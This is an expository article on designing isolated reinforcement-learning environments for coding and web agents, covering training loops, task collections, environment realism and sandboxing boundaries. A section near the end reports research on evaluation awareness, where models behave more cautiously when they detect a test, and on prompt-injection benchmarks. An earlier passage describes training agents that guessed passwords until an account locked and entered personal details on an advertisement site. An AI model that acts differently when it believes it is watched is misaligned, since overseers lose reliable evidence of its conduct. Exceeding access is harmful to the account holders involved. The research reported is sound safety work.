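# Designing isolated reinforcement-learning environments for realistic software tasks

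## What a training environment for software agents consists of

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the result and making the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Developers now use it to train coding agents, which are language models that work on software by issuing commands and reading the output over many turns, instead of giving a single answer. The environment consists of the software the agent acts on during training, the state that software starts in and the actions the agent can take. Much of the earlier reinforcement learning of language models needed hardly any environment, since a mathematics problem requires only an answer and a way to check it. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) treats such problems as a degenerate case in which the environment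 gives no feedback. In software work, each command can change the state that the next one acts on.

### The training loop

One attempt at one task is called an episode, or rollout. In the setup of Golubev and colleagues, an episode starts with the text of a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or request posted on the code-hosting site. The model writes a command, and the environment runs it and returns the output and an exit code, a number that shows whether the command failed. The model reads this and writes the next command, for dozens of turns if necessary. It can use ordinary shell commands, a command that replaces a range of lines in a file, some search tools, and a submit command that ends the episode. A program called the grader then determines whether the attempt succeeded and sets its reward. In this setup, the grader runs a suite of tests on the changed code and gives a reward of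 1 if they pass and 0 if they do not. Earlier steps receive no reward, but Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty if the episode exceeds a set number of steps. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, and the system resets the environment to its exact starting state before the next episode.

These parts differ between setups. In *ECHO* (2026), a study of agents that work in a terminal, the agent has up to ten minutes per task and the tests can run for up to two. An agent can also work through a web browser, a desktop or a programming interface. *ComAct* (2026) describes environments for computer-aided design in which each container holds a complete Windows machine, and the interface offers three calls: run a script, send mouse or keyboard input, and restore the initial state. The model usually runs outside the environment. *SWE-Master* (2026) runs its environments on ordinary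 processors, physically separate from the servers that run the model, so that many busy environments do not slow the model down.

Golubev and colleagues raised the score of an open 72-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 GitHub issues, from 11% to 39%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts first brought it to 20%, mostly by teaching the model to format its commands properly. Reinforcement learning with this loop produced the rest of the gain.

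### Why one task needs many identical starts

A single reward of 1 or 0 after dozens of steps is a poor guide to what the agent did well. The common remedy is group-relative training, often called GRPO after its best-known algorithm. The system runs several episodes of the same task and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of ten episodes succeed, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each success has an advantage of about +1.5 and each failure about −0.65. Every token the model wrote in an episode receives that episode's advantage, and training makes the tokens of successful episodes more likely and those of failed ones less likely. If all ten succeed or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. This happens often. *What Makes Good Data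 for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 2,365 of 3,840 eight-episode groups across three training runs had unequal rewards.

The comparison is fair only if the episodes in a group differ only in what the agent did. If one copy of the environment starts with a leftover file or a slower service, the agent may be credited or blamed for the effect. Random differences like these mostly add noise, which more episodes can average out. Leftovers from earlier episodes are worse, since an agent may learn to rely on them. The number of copies is also large. Each run that Zhang and colleagues examined had 80 updates, with 16 tasks per update and eight episodes per task, for a total of 10,240 episodes. Each update therefore needed 128 starting states, in 16 matching sets of eight.

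### State, actions, transitions and observations

Golubev and colleagues describe the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for acting on a system that is only partly visible. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule, T(z′ | z, a), which gives the probability that action a turns state z into state z′. An observation rule gives the probability of what the agent sees after the state changes, and a reward function scores the action. The agent can't see the state directly, so it chooses each action based on its history, which consists of all its past actions and observations.

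Golubev and colleagues do not list the starting state separately. It deserves its own entry for people who build environments, because they need to copy it before every episode and restore it afterwards. The table describes the five parts for a plain code repository, largely as Golubev and colleagues define them, and for a running application.

| Part | Code repository | Running application |
|---|---|---|
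| State | Files, source code, and any process the agent has started | All of that, plus database rows, waiting jobs, user sessions, the clock, and the records that outside services keep |
| Actions | Shell commands and file edits | Also database queries, clicks in a browser, calls to the application's interface, restarts of services |
| Transition rule | The command runs, and little else happens | The command runs while other processes go on working, and any of them may fail or respond late |
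| Observations | Printed output and exit codes | Also web pages, logs, query results and messages from other people |
| Starting state | One version of the code with its libraries installed | The code, the database, the queue and the outside records, all as they stood at the same moment |

The two columns differ most in their transition rules. In a repository, almost nothing changes between commands, so the same commands produce the same files. In a running application, a background process may pick up a job while the agent is reading a log, so the same commands can lead to different states. *C-World* (2026) accounts for this by defining an agent environment's transition function to cover failures, timeouts and drifting state as well as normal responses. A Berkeley thesis, *Scaling Environments and Verifiers for Software Engineering Agents*, extends the definition to live cloud operations,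 where the environment is a cluster of small services and the agent is graded on the outcome of an incident.

### The small container setup

Most public environments for coding agents are much simpler than the right-hand column. They use one container, a group of processes that has its own file system and settings but shares the host's operating-system kernel. The container starts from an image, a stored package of files with the repository and all its libraries already installed. An image is one kind of snapshot, a saved state of a disk, a database or a whole machine from which copies can start. To reset the environment, the system deletes the container and starts another from the same image. In the following sections, "small container setup" means one container with one repository, graded by its tests, with no running services and no persistent database.

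SWE-Gym, introduced by Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, was the first public training collection of this kind for real software tasks. It has 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories. Each task comes from a pull request (a proposed code change) that the project's maintainers accepted, and consists of the issue text, the code as it stood before the fix, a working installation and the tests. The codebases average about 340,000 lines, and the human fix edits about 70 lines in two or three files. Installation was the hard part because old versions of Python projects need old versions of their libraries, and there is no uniform way to install them. Pan and colleagues spent about 200 hours of manual work and 10,000 processor-core hours on the 11 repositories, and the resulting images took up 6 TB. In their experiments, they fine-tuned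 a model on 491 successful episodes rather than using full reinforcement learning. At that date, most of the benefit of an environment was that it could show which episodes had succeeded.

Manual work of this sort does not scale, and *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated it. Simple filters reduced about 450,000 pull requests to about 153,400 candidates. A language model then read each project's documentation, wrote an installation recipe, and revised it if the installation failed. This produced a working recipe for 31% of the repositories. A task was kept only if at least one of its tests failed before the human fix, every failing test passed after it, and no passing test broke. The final collection contained 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. Golubev and colleagues took their training tasks from this collection.

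By 2026 the collections had grown again, though the totals count different things:

- Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, released 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages with ready-made images. They added more than 120,000 tasks with installation instructions only, which leaves the user to build the containers.
- OpenSWE, the collection that *daVinci-Env* (2026) presents, has 45,320 Python environments from about 12,800 repositories. Building them cost $891,000.
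- SWE-smith plants bugs in working code instead of collecting real ones. Its Python release held 50,908 tasks in September 2026 according to *ThunderSync* (2026), from only 131 repositories.
- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, report 807,693 environments from 52,960 repositories. The work comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which used the environments for its own models, and the paper gives no link for downloading them.

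Prime Intellect, a company that sells training infrastructure, probably had the broadest open catalogue as of July 2026. Its *Scaling Agentic RL* reports about 198,000 software tasks from several collections, including SWE-smith's tasks in other languages, and about 135,000 prebuilt images across all the catalogue's task types.

Not all of these tasks are usable. When Prime Intellect checked SWE-rebench V2, it removed whole languages whose images did not work and tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results on the human fix, and kept 6,275 of the 32,079 tasks. These checks cannot find tests so narrow that they reject other correct fixes, because the human fix always passes its own tests. Zhang and colleagues looked for such tests in SWE-Gym by having two language models judge the tests and then running alternative fixes against them. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had a test that rejects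 some correct fix. Their verdicts depend partly on the models' opinion of what counts as a reasonable fix, but the figure is high enough that the number of tasks is a weak measure of a collection's quality.

### What one container leaves out

The newest collections mostly make the coding task larger. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) presents 10,159 environments in which the agent has to rebuild an entire repository rather than repair one bug. These environments still consist of code and a check that runs it.

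The most obvious thing missing is data. A test creates the two or three records it needs and then discards them, so the agent never encounters ten years of orders, some of them in formats that the current code no longer writes. Usually only one program runs at a time, which rules out faults that arise between programs, such as a job that runs twice. Outside services are either missing or replaced by mocks, which return prepared answers. There are also no other people. By contrast, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, includes a simulated user who answers the agent's questions, and new emails or chat messages can arrive midway and change what the agent should do. Finally, the agent can undo nearly everything, for example by restoring a deleted file from the repository's history, while some real actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

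The methods for building collections probably widen the gap. Badertdinov and colleagues ran every SWE-rebench V2 candidate three times and kept only those whose test results stayed the same. Golubev and colleagues ran the tests of their SWE-rebench tasks 50 times and removed the inconsistent ones. They found that the inconsistency came mostly from calls to external services or from floating-point rounding. Both filters are sensible because an unstable test gives a false reward, but they also discard code that communicates with other systems, so a collection of tens of thousands of tasks may contain very little of it. This does not show how much the omission hurts the agent, but the survey *Work Agents* (2026) cites one matched comparison in which training on connected services instead of single ones raised success on an office-automation benchmark from 12.83% to 33.33%.

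### An online shop that refunds twice

An invented example illustrates the difference, and later sections build on it. An online shop runs on a Python repository and a 20 GB PostgreSQL database. A job queue holds work for a background process, the worker. The shop sends mail through an email service and handles payments and refunds through a payment provider. Some customers have received the same refund twice. The agent must fix the bug and correct the affected orders.

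A late reply causes the duplicate refund. The worker requests a refund and the provider pays it, but the worker stops waiting before the confirmation arrives and records a failure. The queue then runs the job again, and the provider pays a second time. A common fix is to attach the same unique key to every attempt at a given refund, so that the provider can recognise the repeat and ignore it.

In the small version, the agent gets a container with the repository from before the fix, and a mock replaces the payment provider. The hidden test runs the same refund job twice. On the first attempt, the mock pays and then reports a timeout. The test passes if the mock has recorded exactly one payment. This is a fair exercise in reading and changing code, but the test's author had to know the cause of the fault in advance and build it into the mock, because a mock that always responds immediately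 would never produce the fault. The container also has no orders, so the agent can't do the other half of the task, which is to correct them.

The full-stack version runs the application together with its database and the services it depends on. In this case it runs the web application, the worker, the queue and PostgreSQL, with stand-ins for the email service and the payment provider that record what they have sent and paid. Now the agent has to find the affected orders, and it can't identify them from the shop's database alone, because each has one failed refund and one successful refund there, which looks normal. Only the provider's records show two payments. Some orders have two legitimate refunds, for two returned items, and the agent must leave those alone. To correct an order, it adds the missing payment to the shop's records and marks the order for staff, who decide whether to ask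 for the money back. If the agent restarts the worker before the fix is in place, the jobs still in the queue may pay more customers twice and send each of them an email.

This version is much harder to reset. SWE-Gym's images average about 2.5 GB per task, and the shop's database alone is eight times that size. A group of eight episodes with a full copy each would take 160 GB, and an update as large as those of Zhang and colleagues, with 128 episodes, would take about 2.6 TB if every task were like this one. Each copy of the database must also match its queue and its provider's records. If the queue was copied a minute after the database, a refund job may have left the queue while the database still lists it as waiting, and the agent would face a second, unintended fault.

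## Deciding how much realism the task needs

Before building anything, the team should write down the work the agent has to learn, because that determines how much of the real application to copy. If the agent is learning to handle refunds for an online shop, a team that copies the whole shop will spend months on product search and delivery tracking that no episode uses. But if the team copies too little, the agent can't finish the task, or can finish it only in ways that would fail in the real shop.

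### From workflows to a list of parts

A workflow is a complete piece of work, such as paying a refund. The procedure has three steps:

1. List the workflows the agent must learn, along with the ways each one goes wrong.
2. Trace each workflow through the running application, and note every record it reads or changes and every program or outside service it passes through.
3. Build those parts and omit the rest.

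In the shop, a refund begins when a staff member approves it in the web application. The application writes a row to PostgreSQL and puts a job in the queue. The worker takes the job, sends the refund request to the payment provider, waits for confirmation, updates the row and emails the customer through the email service. The workflow therefore needs six parts. Finding the customers who received two refunds requires no additional part, but the payment provider must keep a record of its payments that the agent can search. No workflow uses product search or delivery tracking, so the team builds neither.

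Failures belong on the list because a provider built only for the normal case never times out, so it never produces the double refund. Mishra (2026), in *From RL to IRL*, describes two episodes from early training runs at Amazon's AGI Lab in which an agent met such interruptions while trying to submit an expense claim. In one, the login session had expired, and the agent guessed passwords until the account locked. In the other, the agent clicked a button in an advertisement that looked like the real Submit button and began to enter personal details on another website. Mishra recommends building slow pages, pop-ups, shifting layouts and changes in account status into the environment, which benchmarks usually lack. Kara, Faisal and Nath point out in *WAREX* that containers and stable networks make websites behave deterministically, while real connections fail in many ways.

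Training depends on comparing episodes within a group, and disturbances such as delays complicate that comparison because they must be the same in every episode. One remedy is to make the delay part of the starting state, so that the same request times out each time.

### Depth relative to the workflows

*Echoverse*, a July 2026 Microsoft Research report by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, gives the fullest published account of this approach. The team built twelve environments for agents that operate applications through a web browser. Ten are complete applications, including a bank, a code-hosting site and a lodging marketplace. The other two each train agents on a single kind of control, either date pickers or search filters.

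They call an environment deep if it supports every workflow its tasks require, from start to finish through the interface, and if each workflow changes the stored data in a way that a grader can check. Whether an environment is deep therefore depends on its tasks. A bank without a mortgage page is deep enough if no task involves mortgages. A booking site with many pages is still shallow if a task requires entering the number of guests and the site can't record it. Depth is also separate from size, which varies widely. The calendar application has about 2,200 database rows, and the forum has about four million.

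Pandya and colleagues break the requirement down into five properties. The last column applies them to the shop.

| Property | What it requires | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural fidelity | Controls, permissions and errors follow the logic of the product | A repeated refund request with the same key does not pay again |
| Coherent state | A change appears everywhere it should | An order that the agent marks for review appears in the staff's list |
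| Workflow depth | An early choice limits what can happen later | Restarting the worker before the fix may pay more customers twice |
| Authoritative verification | Success depends on stored data, whatever the screen shows | The provider's records show no new double payments |
| Domain value | The workflow is worth improving | Double refunds cost the shop money |

Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL*, published in April 2026, gives its own list of five requirements. Realism means that page structure, layout and scripts are similar enough to the open web for skills to transfer. Explorability means that pages and buttons off the correct path also work. If they are fake, the agent learns a single path and fails when something unexpected happens. Data diversity means many records and varied layouts, so that the agent can't memorise a few. The other two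 are correct verifiers (the graders) and stable infrastructure.

Both lists include proper application behavior and a correct grader. Amazon AGI Lab puts appearance first, while Pandya and colleagues give up some of it for control. Pandya and colleagues also leave out stable infrastructure, which they regard as ordinary engineering, though teams still need it. They add coherent state and workflow depth because a copy can look convincing without either. Amazon AGI Lab presents its list as practical experience and reports no experiment that tests it.

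To make depth checkable, Pandya and colleagues turn the workflows into a list of claims before they generate the application. A claim for the shop might be that two requests without a key produce two payments in the provider's records. Software agents then test each claim against the running application and repair what fails. An environment goes to the next stage only when at least 95% of its claims hold and no serious fault remains. Another agent then checks that each task is possible by using the interface and reading the source code and database. This agent can tell an impossible task from a hard one, which can't be done by counting failed attempts.

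The method doesn't reveal which workflows a team forgot, so an environment can satisfy every claim on a poor list and still teach an agent very little.

### The depth experiment

Pandya and colleagues tested the effect of environment depth on two live websites, the recipe site Allrecipes and Hugging Face, where developers share machine-learning models. They started with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and gave it a little training in the format of browser actions. They then trained one version on episodes from a shallow environment for these two sites and another on episodes from a deep one. Tasks in the shallow environment were short and self-contained, while those in the deep one had dependent steps, so an early action changed what the agent could do later. The starting model and both trained versions then attempted tasks on the real sites from WebVoyager, a public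 benchmark.

On Allrecipes, the starting model completed 80.0% of the tasks. The shallow training lowered this to 75.0%, while the deep training raised it to 85.0%. On Hugging Face, the starting model scored 48.0%, the shallow training left that unchanged, and the deep training raised it to 65.0%. The deep version also got stuck less often, using up all its steps on 9 of the 37 Hugging Face tasks, down from 15.

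The gain on Hugging Face is only about six tasks. If the two models were equally good and their attempts independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. With a few dozen tasks per site, the changes on Allrecipes are one or two tasks in each direction, so there is very little evidence that shallow training does harm. Pandya and colleagues claim only that a shallow environment can be worse than no training, and they decline to estimate how much depth helps. The two sets of training episodes were also similar in size but not matched one for one, so the claim in Microsoft's accompanying blog post, *Echoverse*, that only depth differs is stronger than the report supports.

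The comparison also changed the tasks along with the application. An application that fully supports a set of short tasks would count as deep under the report's definition, so the experiment mostly tests one of the five properties, workflow depth. A team could instead write longer tasks with dependent steps for the application it already has, which would take less work than building a deeper application.

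Finally, both versions of the small model learned by imitating successful attempts by GPT-5.4, a much larger model from OpenAI. Under reinforcement learning, an agent explores by itself. A shallow application might then do more harm, because the agent would find every shortcut in it, or less, because the agent would also practise recovering from mistakes. Pandya and colleagues did not test which of these happens.

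### Variety, volume and transfer to live sites

The main experiment trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on 21,009 successful episodes from all twelve environments. The model's average score on tasks in those environments rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, while GPT-5.4 scored 80.7%. The tasks included some forms of the two controls that were absent from its training data. The gains were much smaller on live websites. The table gives the results for WebVoyager and for Online-Mind2Web, a similar benchmark. "Hosted" means that the agent connected through a commercial browser service that avoids most of the blocks websites place on automated visitors.

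| Benchmark | Connection | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Hosted | 66.5% | 71.5% | 5.0 |
| WebVoyager | Data centre | 50.9% | 55.6% | 4.7 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Hosted | 40.5% | 43.4% | 2.9 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Data centre | 29.5% | 37.2% | 7.7 |

All four results improved, and none of the training episodes came from a live site, so some skill carried over. But the type of connection alone changes the starting model's WebVoyager score by 15.6 points, about three times the gain from training. Pandya and colleagues attribute the modest gains to a mismatch between the benchmarks, which mostly test finding information on public pages, and their environments, where the model works behind a login and changes stored data. When they added their code-hosting application to an earlier, smaller training mix, the score on the live GitHub site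 rose from 58.5% to 63.4%, which supports their explanation.

The same study also compared collecting more episodes with building more environments. With the environments fixed, going from 6,400 to about 20,000 episodes kept raising the average score inside them. On live sites, however, the WebVoyager score rose only from 54.8% to 55.6%, and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. Adding environments kept improving the average, and the WebVoyager score was highest with the full set. Once a team with a fixed budget has collected a few thousand episodes in one application, these results favour building a second and third over collecting another ten thousand episodes in the first. The evidence again comes from imitation, and from one small model.

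The two narrow environments provide variety more cheaply. The date-picker environment shows six kinds of picker in 100 interfaces and keeps ten unfamiliar kinds for testing. Training on date pickers and filters together raised the score on unfamiliar pickers from 34.0% to 57.3%, and on Online-Mind2Web from 29.5% to 34.3%. An equivalent for the shop might be a tiny application that only retries failed requests, built in fifty variants. If an agent keeps failing at one thing, building a small environment for it could be a better use of money than building a larger shop.

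### The reinforcement-learning run

Pandya and colleagues then trained their model further with reinforcement learning in five of the complete applications. They used 353 different tasks that the model had solved in one to three of four attempts, so that most groups of episodes would contain both successes and failures. After 50 training steps, the score on 125 other tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0%, a gain of eleven or twelve tasks.

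This shows that the environments can support reinforcement learning, which depends on the resets, the parallel copies and the grader all working. It does not show that what the model learned transfers outside those environments. The 125 test tasks were new, but they came from the same five applications, with the same screens and seed data. A model that has learned where the booking site puts its guest counter will score higher on new bookings there, whether or not it has learned anything about other booking sites. Pandya and colleagues report no live-site score for the model after this run, so their evidence does not show whether reinforcement learning in a copy improves work in the original, which matters most to a builder of training environments.

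Depth probably also matters when an agent changes an application's code, as the shop's agent does, but Echoverse does not test this. Its agents operate finished applications through their web pages, and each application is self-contained, with a small SQLite database. The shop's application has a queue, a worker and an outside payment provider.

### The case for one container and a test suite

The small container setup has strong advantages, and the evidence for full-stack environments is too thin to justify dismissing them. The most obvious advantage is cost, which is about $20 per environment for OpenSWE. *Skill Issue* (2026), a study of written guidance for coding agents, used one image per repository and started a fresh container from it for every attempt. One repository yielded 119 graded tasks from 660 accepted pull requests, and another yielded 131 from 452.

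Repositories also supply tasks in the form of accepted pull requests. *SETA* (2026), which covers other kinds of terminal work, had no such supply, so it converted material from many sources into tasks and then checked them. A small container is also easy to reset, and its tests give a definite answer, though sometimes a wrong one. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) identifies working installations as the bottleneck for collecting tasks, and its analysis of what coding tasks have in common suggests that training on tasks that need no installation can also help.

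Training on small tasks can also have broad effects. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) applied reinforcement learning to Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters. They used only 1,700 tasks, 1,000 of which involved changing a repository and 700 producing something in a terminal. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro (repository tasks) and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (terminal tasks). On SWE-Marathon, where agents spend hours building complete systems, it solved five of 20 tasks, up from one.

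Mehta and colleagues compared attempts from before and after training and concluded that the model had mostly learned to finish its work. In one task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model met the whole specification. It also tested what the task asked for instead of what it had built, and protected features that were supposed to stay the same. An agent repairing the shop needs all of these habits. However, the study reports only one training run and one evaluation run per benchmark, and the researchers work for Surge AI, which supplied the tasks.

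### Does repository practice carry over to running services?

The cleanest test would be to train an agent by reinforcement learning on repository tasks alone and then evaluate it on applications with running services. No known study from 2025 or 2026 does this, though one may exist. Mehta and colleagues come closest, but their training mix included terminal tasks, so it is unclear how much the repository tasks contributed.

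Several studies find transfer between repositories and terminals. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), a model's average on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 47.0% to 50.0% after it was trained to imitate about 10,300 episodes from software repositories. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) reports transfer in the opposite direction, from terminal training to repository tasks. The 9-billion-parameter model in *ReTerm* (2026) gained 14.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 13.2 on SWE-bench Verified. But the format of Terminal-Bench tasks is much closer to the small container setup than to the shop, even though some of them involve configuring a system. Each task consists of an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Even among terminal tasks, results on one collection may be a poor guide to results on another.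 In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built tasks from recordings of real terminal sessions and found that scores on them correlated only weakly (0.20) with scores on expert-written benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench. They tested only eight models, so the figure is imprecise.

*ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does test services while they are running. In each of its 224 tasks, the agent changes the code of a web service. The grader then starts the service and sends it requests, and the agent succeeds only if the answers are correct. Training on general coding episodes raised the success rate of a model with 32 billion parameters from 8.9% to 33.8%, and that of a model with 8 billion from 8.3% to 13.9%. This training was again imitation, and the paper does not separate repository tasks from the other coding episodes.

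In 92 of the tasks, the agent has to set up the service as well as write its code. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got fewer than half of these services to start, but those that did start passed more than 80% of the functional tests. These are models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, repository training leaves out the skill of setting up a service, because in a repository task someone else has already done the installation.

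A team could run the missing experiment now by training two copies of a model for the same number of episodes, one on repository tasks and the other on running applications. It could then test both on ABC-Bench or *BackendForge* (2026), a set of 56 tasks that are also graded only on a service's responses to requests. Until then, a reasonable plan is to use small containers for most practice in reading, changing and testing code, and to build a full-stack environment for workflows whose success depends on something outside the files.

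### Agents that recognise a test

Another argument for realism concerns safety more than skill. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test or simulation. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, its good behaviour in tests is a poor predictor of its behaviour in real use.

Li, Chew and colleagues, in *WARP*, measured this on four benchmarks of prompt injection, an attack that hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. They collected 4,608 episodes from six leading models and asked the models to judge the purpose of each. The models classified more than half as evaluations on every benchmark. On three of the four, models also mentioned unprompted that they might be in a test. Asking about an episode's purpose may itself suggest the idea, so a further experiment is more convincing evidence that believing they were in a test changed what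 the models did. On a benchmark called DoomArena, adding a sentence stating that the episode was an evaluation cut the share of successful attacks by 10.9 percentage points, while a sentence of the same length about something else did not reduce it.

Li and colleagues also wrote software that produces more realistic attack tasks. On 50 of these, attacks succeeded 80.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% on DoomArena and 27.0% on WASP, another of the four benchmarks. The difference can't be attributed to realism alone, because the new tasks also used stronger attacks that adapt to the agent.

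These measurements come from safety benchmarks, so applying them to training requires a further inference. An agent that can recognise its training environment could plausibly learn to be careful with customers' money only when the customers look invented, but WARP does not test this. There is some evidence that training affects evaluation awareness. According to a forum post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic reported that awareness rose steadily while its model Opus 4.5 went through reinforcement learning. The report does not establish that unrealistic environments caused the rise.

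This argument requires a different kind of realism from the depth argument. An agent can learn a refund workflow from a customer called Test User 14, but that name reveals the simulation, as do 5,000 orders created in the same second or a payment provider whose address contains the word "mock". Pandya and colleagues accept less surface realism in return for control, which makes sense for teaching a skill but may be a mistake for teaching caution. Some of these clues are easy to remove. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* reworded test prompts to sound like real use without changing their meaning, which raised the average score on its measure of realism by 30%. Disguising a whole application is harder, and a model can still notice that its emails never get replies.

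### Decisions for the shop

If the agent only had to repair the refund code, the small version of the task would be enough. The full task needs a functional clone of the provider, a rebuilt version that keeps its own state and follows the original's logic, because prepared answers can't keep track of payments. Using the companies' live services would avoid the work of building replacements, but an agent in training would move real money.

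| Part | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Web application and worker | Run for real | The agent has to change their code and restart them |
| Job queue | Run for real | The waiting jobs determine what a restart does |
| PostgreSQL | Run for real | The agent searches and corrects its rows, and the application depends on how it handles simultaneous changes |
| Payment provider | Functional clone | It has to remember payments, recognise a repeated key and sometimes answer late |
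| Email service | Mock with a log | The application needs only a confirmation, and the log shows which customers would have received a message |
| Staff who review marked orders | Omit | The task ends when the agent marks the order |
| Banks and card networks | Omit | The shop deals only with the provider |
| Product search and delivery tracking | Omit | No workflow on the list uses them |

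## Isolating the code the agent runs, at training scale

An agent in training can run any command, and many of its early commands are mistakes. The boundary around each episode has to protect both the host machine and the other episodes. An agent that fills a shared disk or crashes a shared machine lowers the rewards of agents that did nothing wrong. The boundary also has to use few resources, since training needs so many copies of the environment. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains its agents, where a single job may request up to 32,000 environments.

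### What each boundary shares with the host

Every program sends requests, called system calls, to the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. The five common boundaries differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the agent's programs can reach. In the table, a hypervisor is the program that runs virtual machines, and a running snapshot includes the memory of the running programs as well as their files.

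| Boundary | Shared with the host | What a fault there exposes | Start time and memory | Several containers inside | Running snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private directory | The kernel, attached folders and devices | The host and every other episode | Lowest, mostly the time to unpack files | No | No, files only |
| Container | The kernel | The host and every container on it | Low | Only with extra privileges | Only with special tools |
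| Container behind gVisor | The few system calls that gVisor passes on | The host, but only after gVisor itself has failed | Between a container and a freshly booted microVM | Yes, with extra privileges | Yes |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor and a few virtual devices | The host and its other microVMs | Slower to boot, plus memory for a second kernel | Yes | Yes |
| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor and many virtual devices | The host and its other machines | Highest | Yes | Yes |

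The table omits storage, which depends more on packaging than on the isolation boundary. In one week, DeepSeek's containers used 82.8 TB of images for 102,171 task workspaces, and its microVMs used 50.9 TB for 53,590. Both come to a little under 1 GB per workspace.

### Private directories: how SWE-MiniSandbox works

The weakest boundary gives each episode its own directory and hides the rest of the file system. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MiniSandbox*, built a training system this way for Python repositories. They prepare each task once:

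1. Install several versions of Python in a shared folder on the host.
2. Create a virtual environment for the task. This is a folder with the project's own libraries, which borrows Python itself from the shared folder and so takes only about 100 MB.
3. Install the libraries, apply the human fix and run the tests. Keep the task only if they pass.
4. Pack the virtual environment and the repository into compressed archives.

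At the start of an episode, the system then sets up the sandbox:

1. Create a mount namespace, which gives the episode a private list of the folders attached to its file system.
2. Attach the shared Python folder, and system folders such as /dev, to a private directory.
3. Unpack the archives there. The virtual environment has to keep the path it was built at, because its files contain that path.
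4. Run chroot, a Linux command that makes the private directory look like the top of the file system, so that programs inside can't open files outside it.
5. Open a terminal session for the agent.

The disk limits how many episodes can start together. The system admits a new unpacking job only if the total bandwidth used by all jobs stays within the disk's limit, which Yuan and colleagues set to 2,000 MB per second. If each job used 100 MB per second, 20 could run at once and the rest would wait.

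With 128 environments running in parallel, preparation took an average of 23.6 seconds, about a quarter of the 88.9 seconds containers took. The archives for SWE-smith's tasks took up 13.5 GB, about 5% of the 295 GB that the container images need. The saving was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where the archives took up 89 GB instead of 605 GB (15%). The 5% figure needs qualifying because only about 20,000 of SWE-smith's 50,000 tasks worked with the default installation commands. Yuan and colleagues dropped the others, some of which would presumably have needed more than a Python folder.

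Training went equally well with both methods. After reinforcement learning in MiniSandbox, a model with 3 billion parameters rose from 5.8% to 9.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and its counterpart trained in containers rose from 5.2% to 8.6%. The differences between methods were also small for two larger models. For ordinary Python repositories, weaker isolation does not seem to reduce what the agent learns.

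The speed advantage depends on the load. With 256 environments on one machine, preparation took 116 seconds, almost as long as with containers (124 seconds), and whole episodes averaged 551 seconds, compared with 431 for containers. Spreading the 256 environments over two machines brought preparation back down to 21 seconds.

### What a private directory does not protect

Yuan and colleagues describe their isolation boundary as less suitable for untrusted or malicious code. Every episode uses the host's kernel directly. Chroot changes which files a program can see, but it was not designed as a security barrier, and a program with administrator rights can usually get out. The system does not use cgroups, the kernel feature that limits the memory and processor time of a group of programs, so a runaway test can slow down every other episode on the machine. If one of the attached folders is writable,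 a file left there could remain for the next episode.

The method also runs only on Linux, can't support tasks that change the kernel, and gives less precise control over the network than Docker, the most common container software. Code from a model in training is untrusted almost by definition, so MiniSandbox is best kept for small research runs on machines that hold nothing valuable. It would also suit the online shop poorly, because PostgreSQL and the job queue are not Python libraries, and several copies on one machine could conflict over network ports.

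### Containers and the kernel they share

A container adds most of what the private directory lacks. It has its own list of processes, its own network and its own resource limits, and its image includes system software as well as Python libraries. But it shares the host's kernel. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on starting microVMs, notes that a single kernel vulnerability can compromise every customer on the same server.

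An agent can cause damage by accident. One of DeepSeek's agents ran a text search from the root of the file system, which read a special kernel file, triggered a bug and crashed the kernel. A crash like this stops every container on that kernel, so other agents' episodes fail for reasons unrelated to their actions. The training system has to recognise these as infrastructure failures and exclude them from training, or it will penalise whatever those agents were doing.

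DeepSeek runs its containers inside full virtual machines, so a kernel crash takes down one virtual machine rather than the whole physical machine. This is a sensible default for repository tasks, because the virtual machine protects the host while the containers keep overhead low. Huang and colleagues have seen at least 3,200 containers run stably on one physical machine, compared with 800 microVMs. A machine can hold this many because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. About 90% of the environments used no more than 5% of the processor time they had requested.

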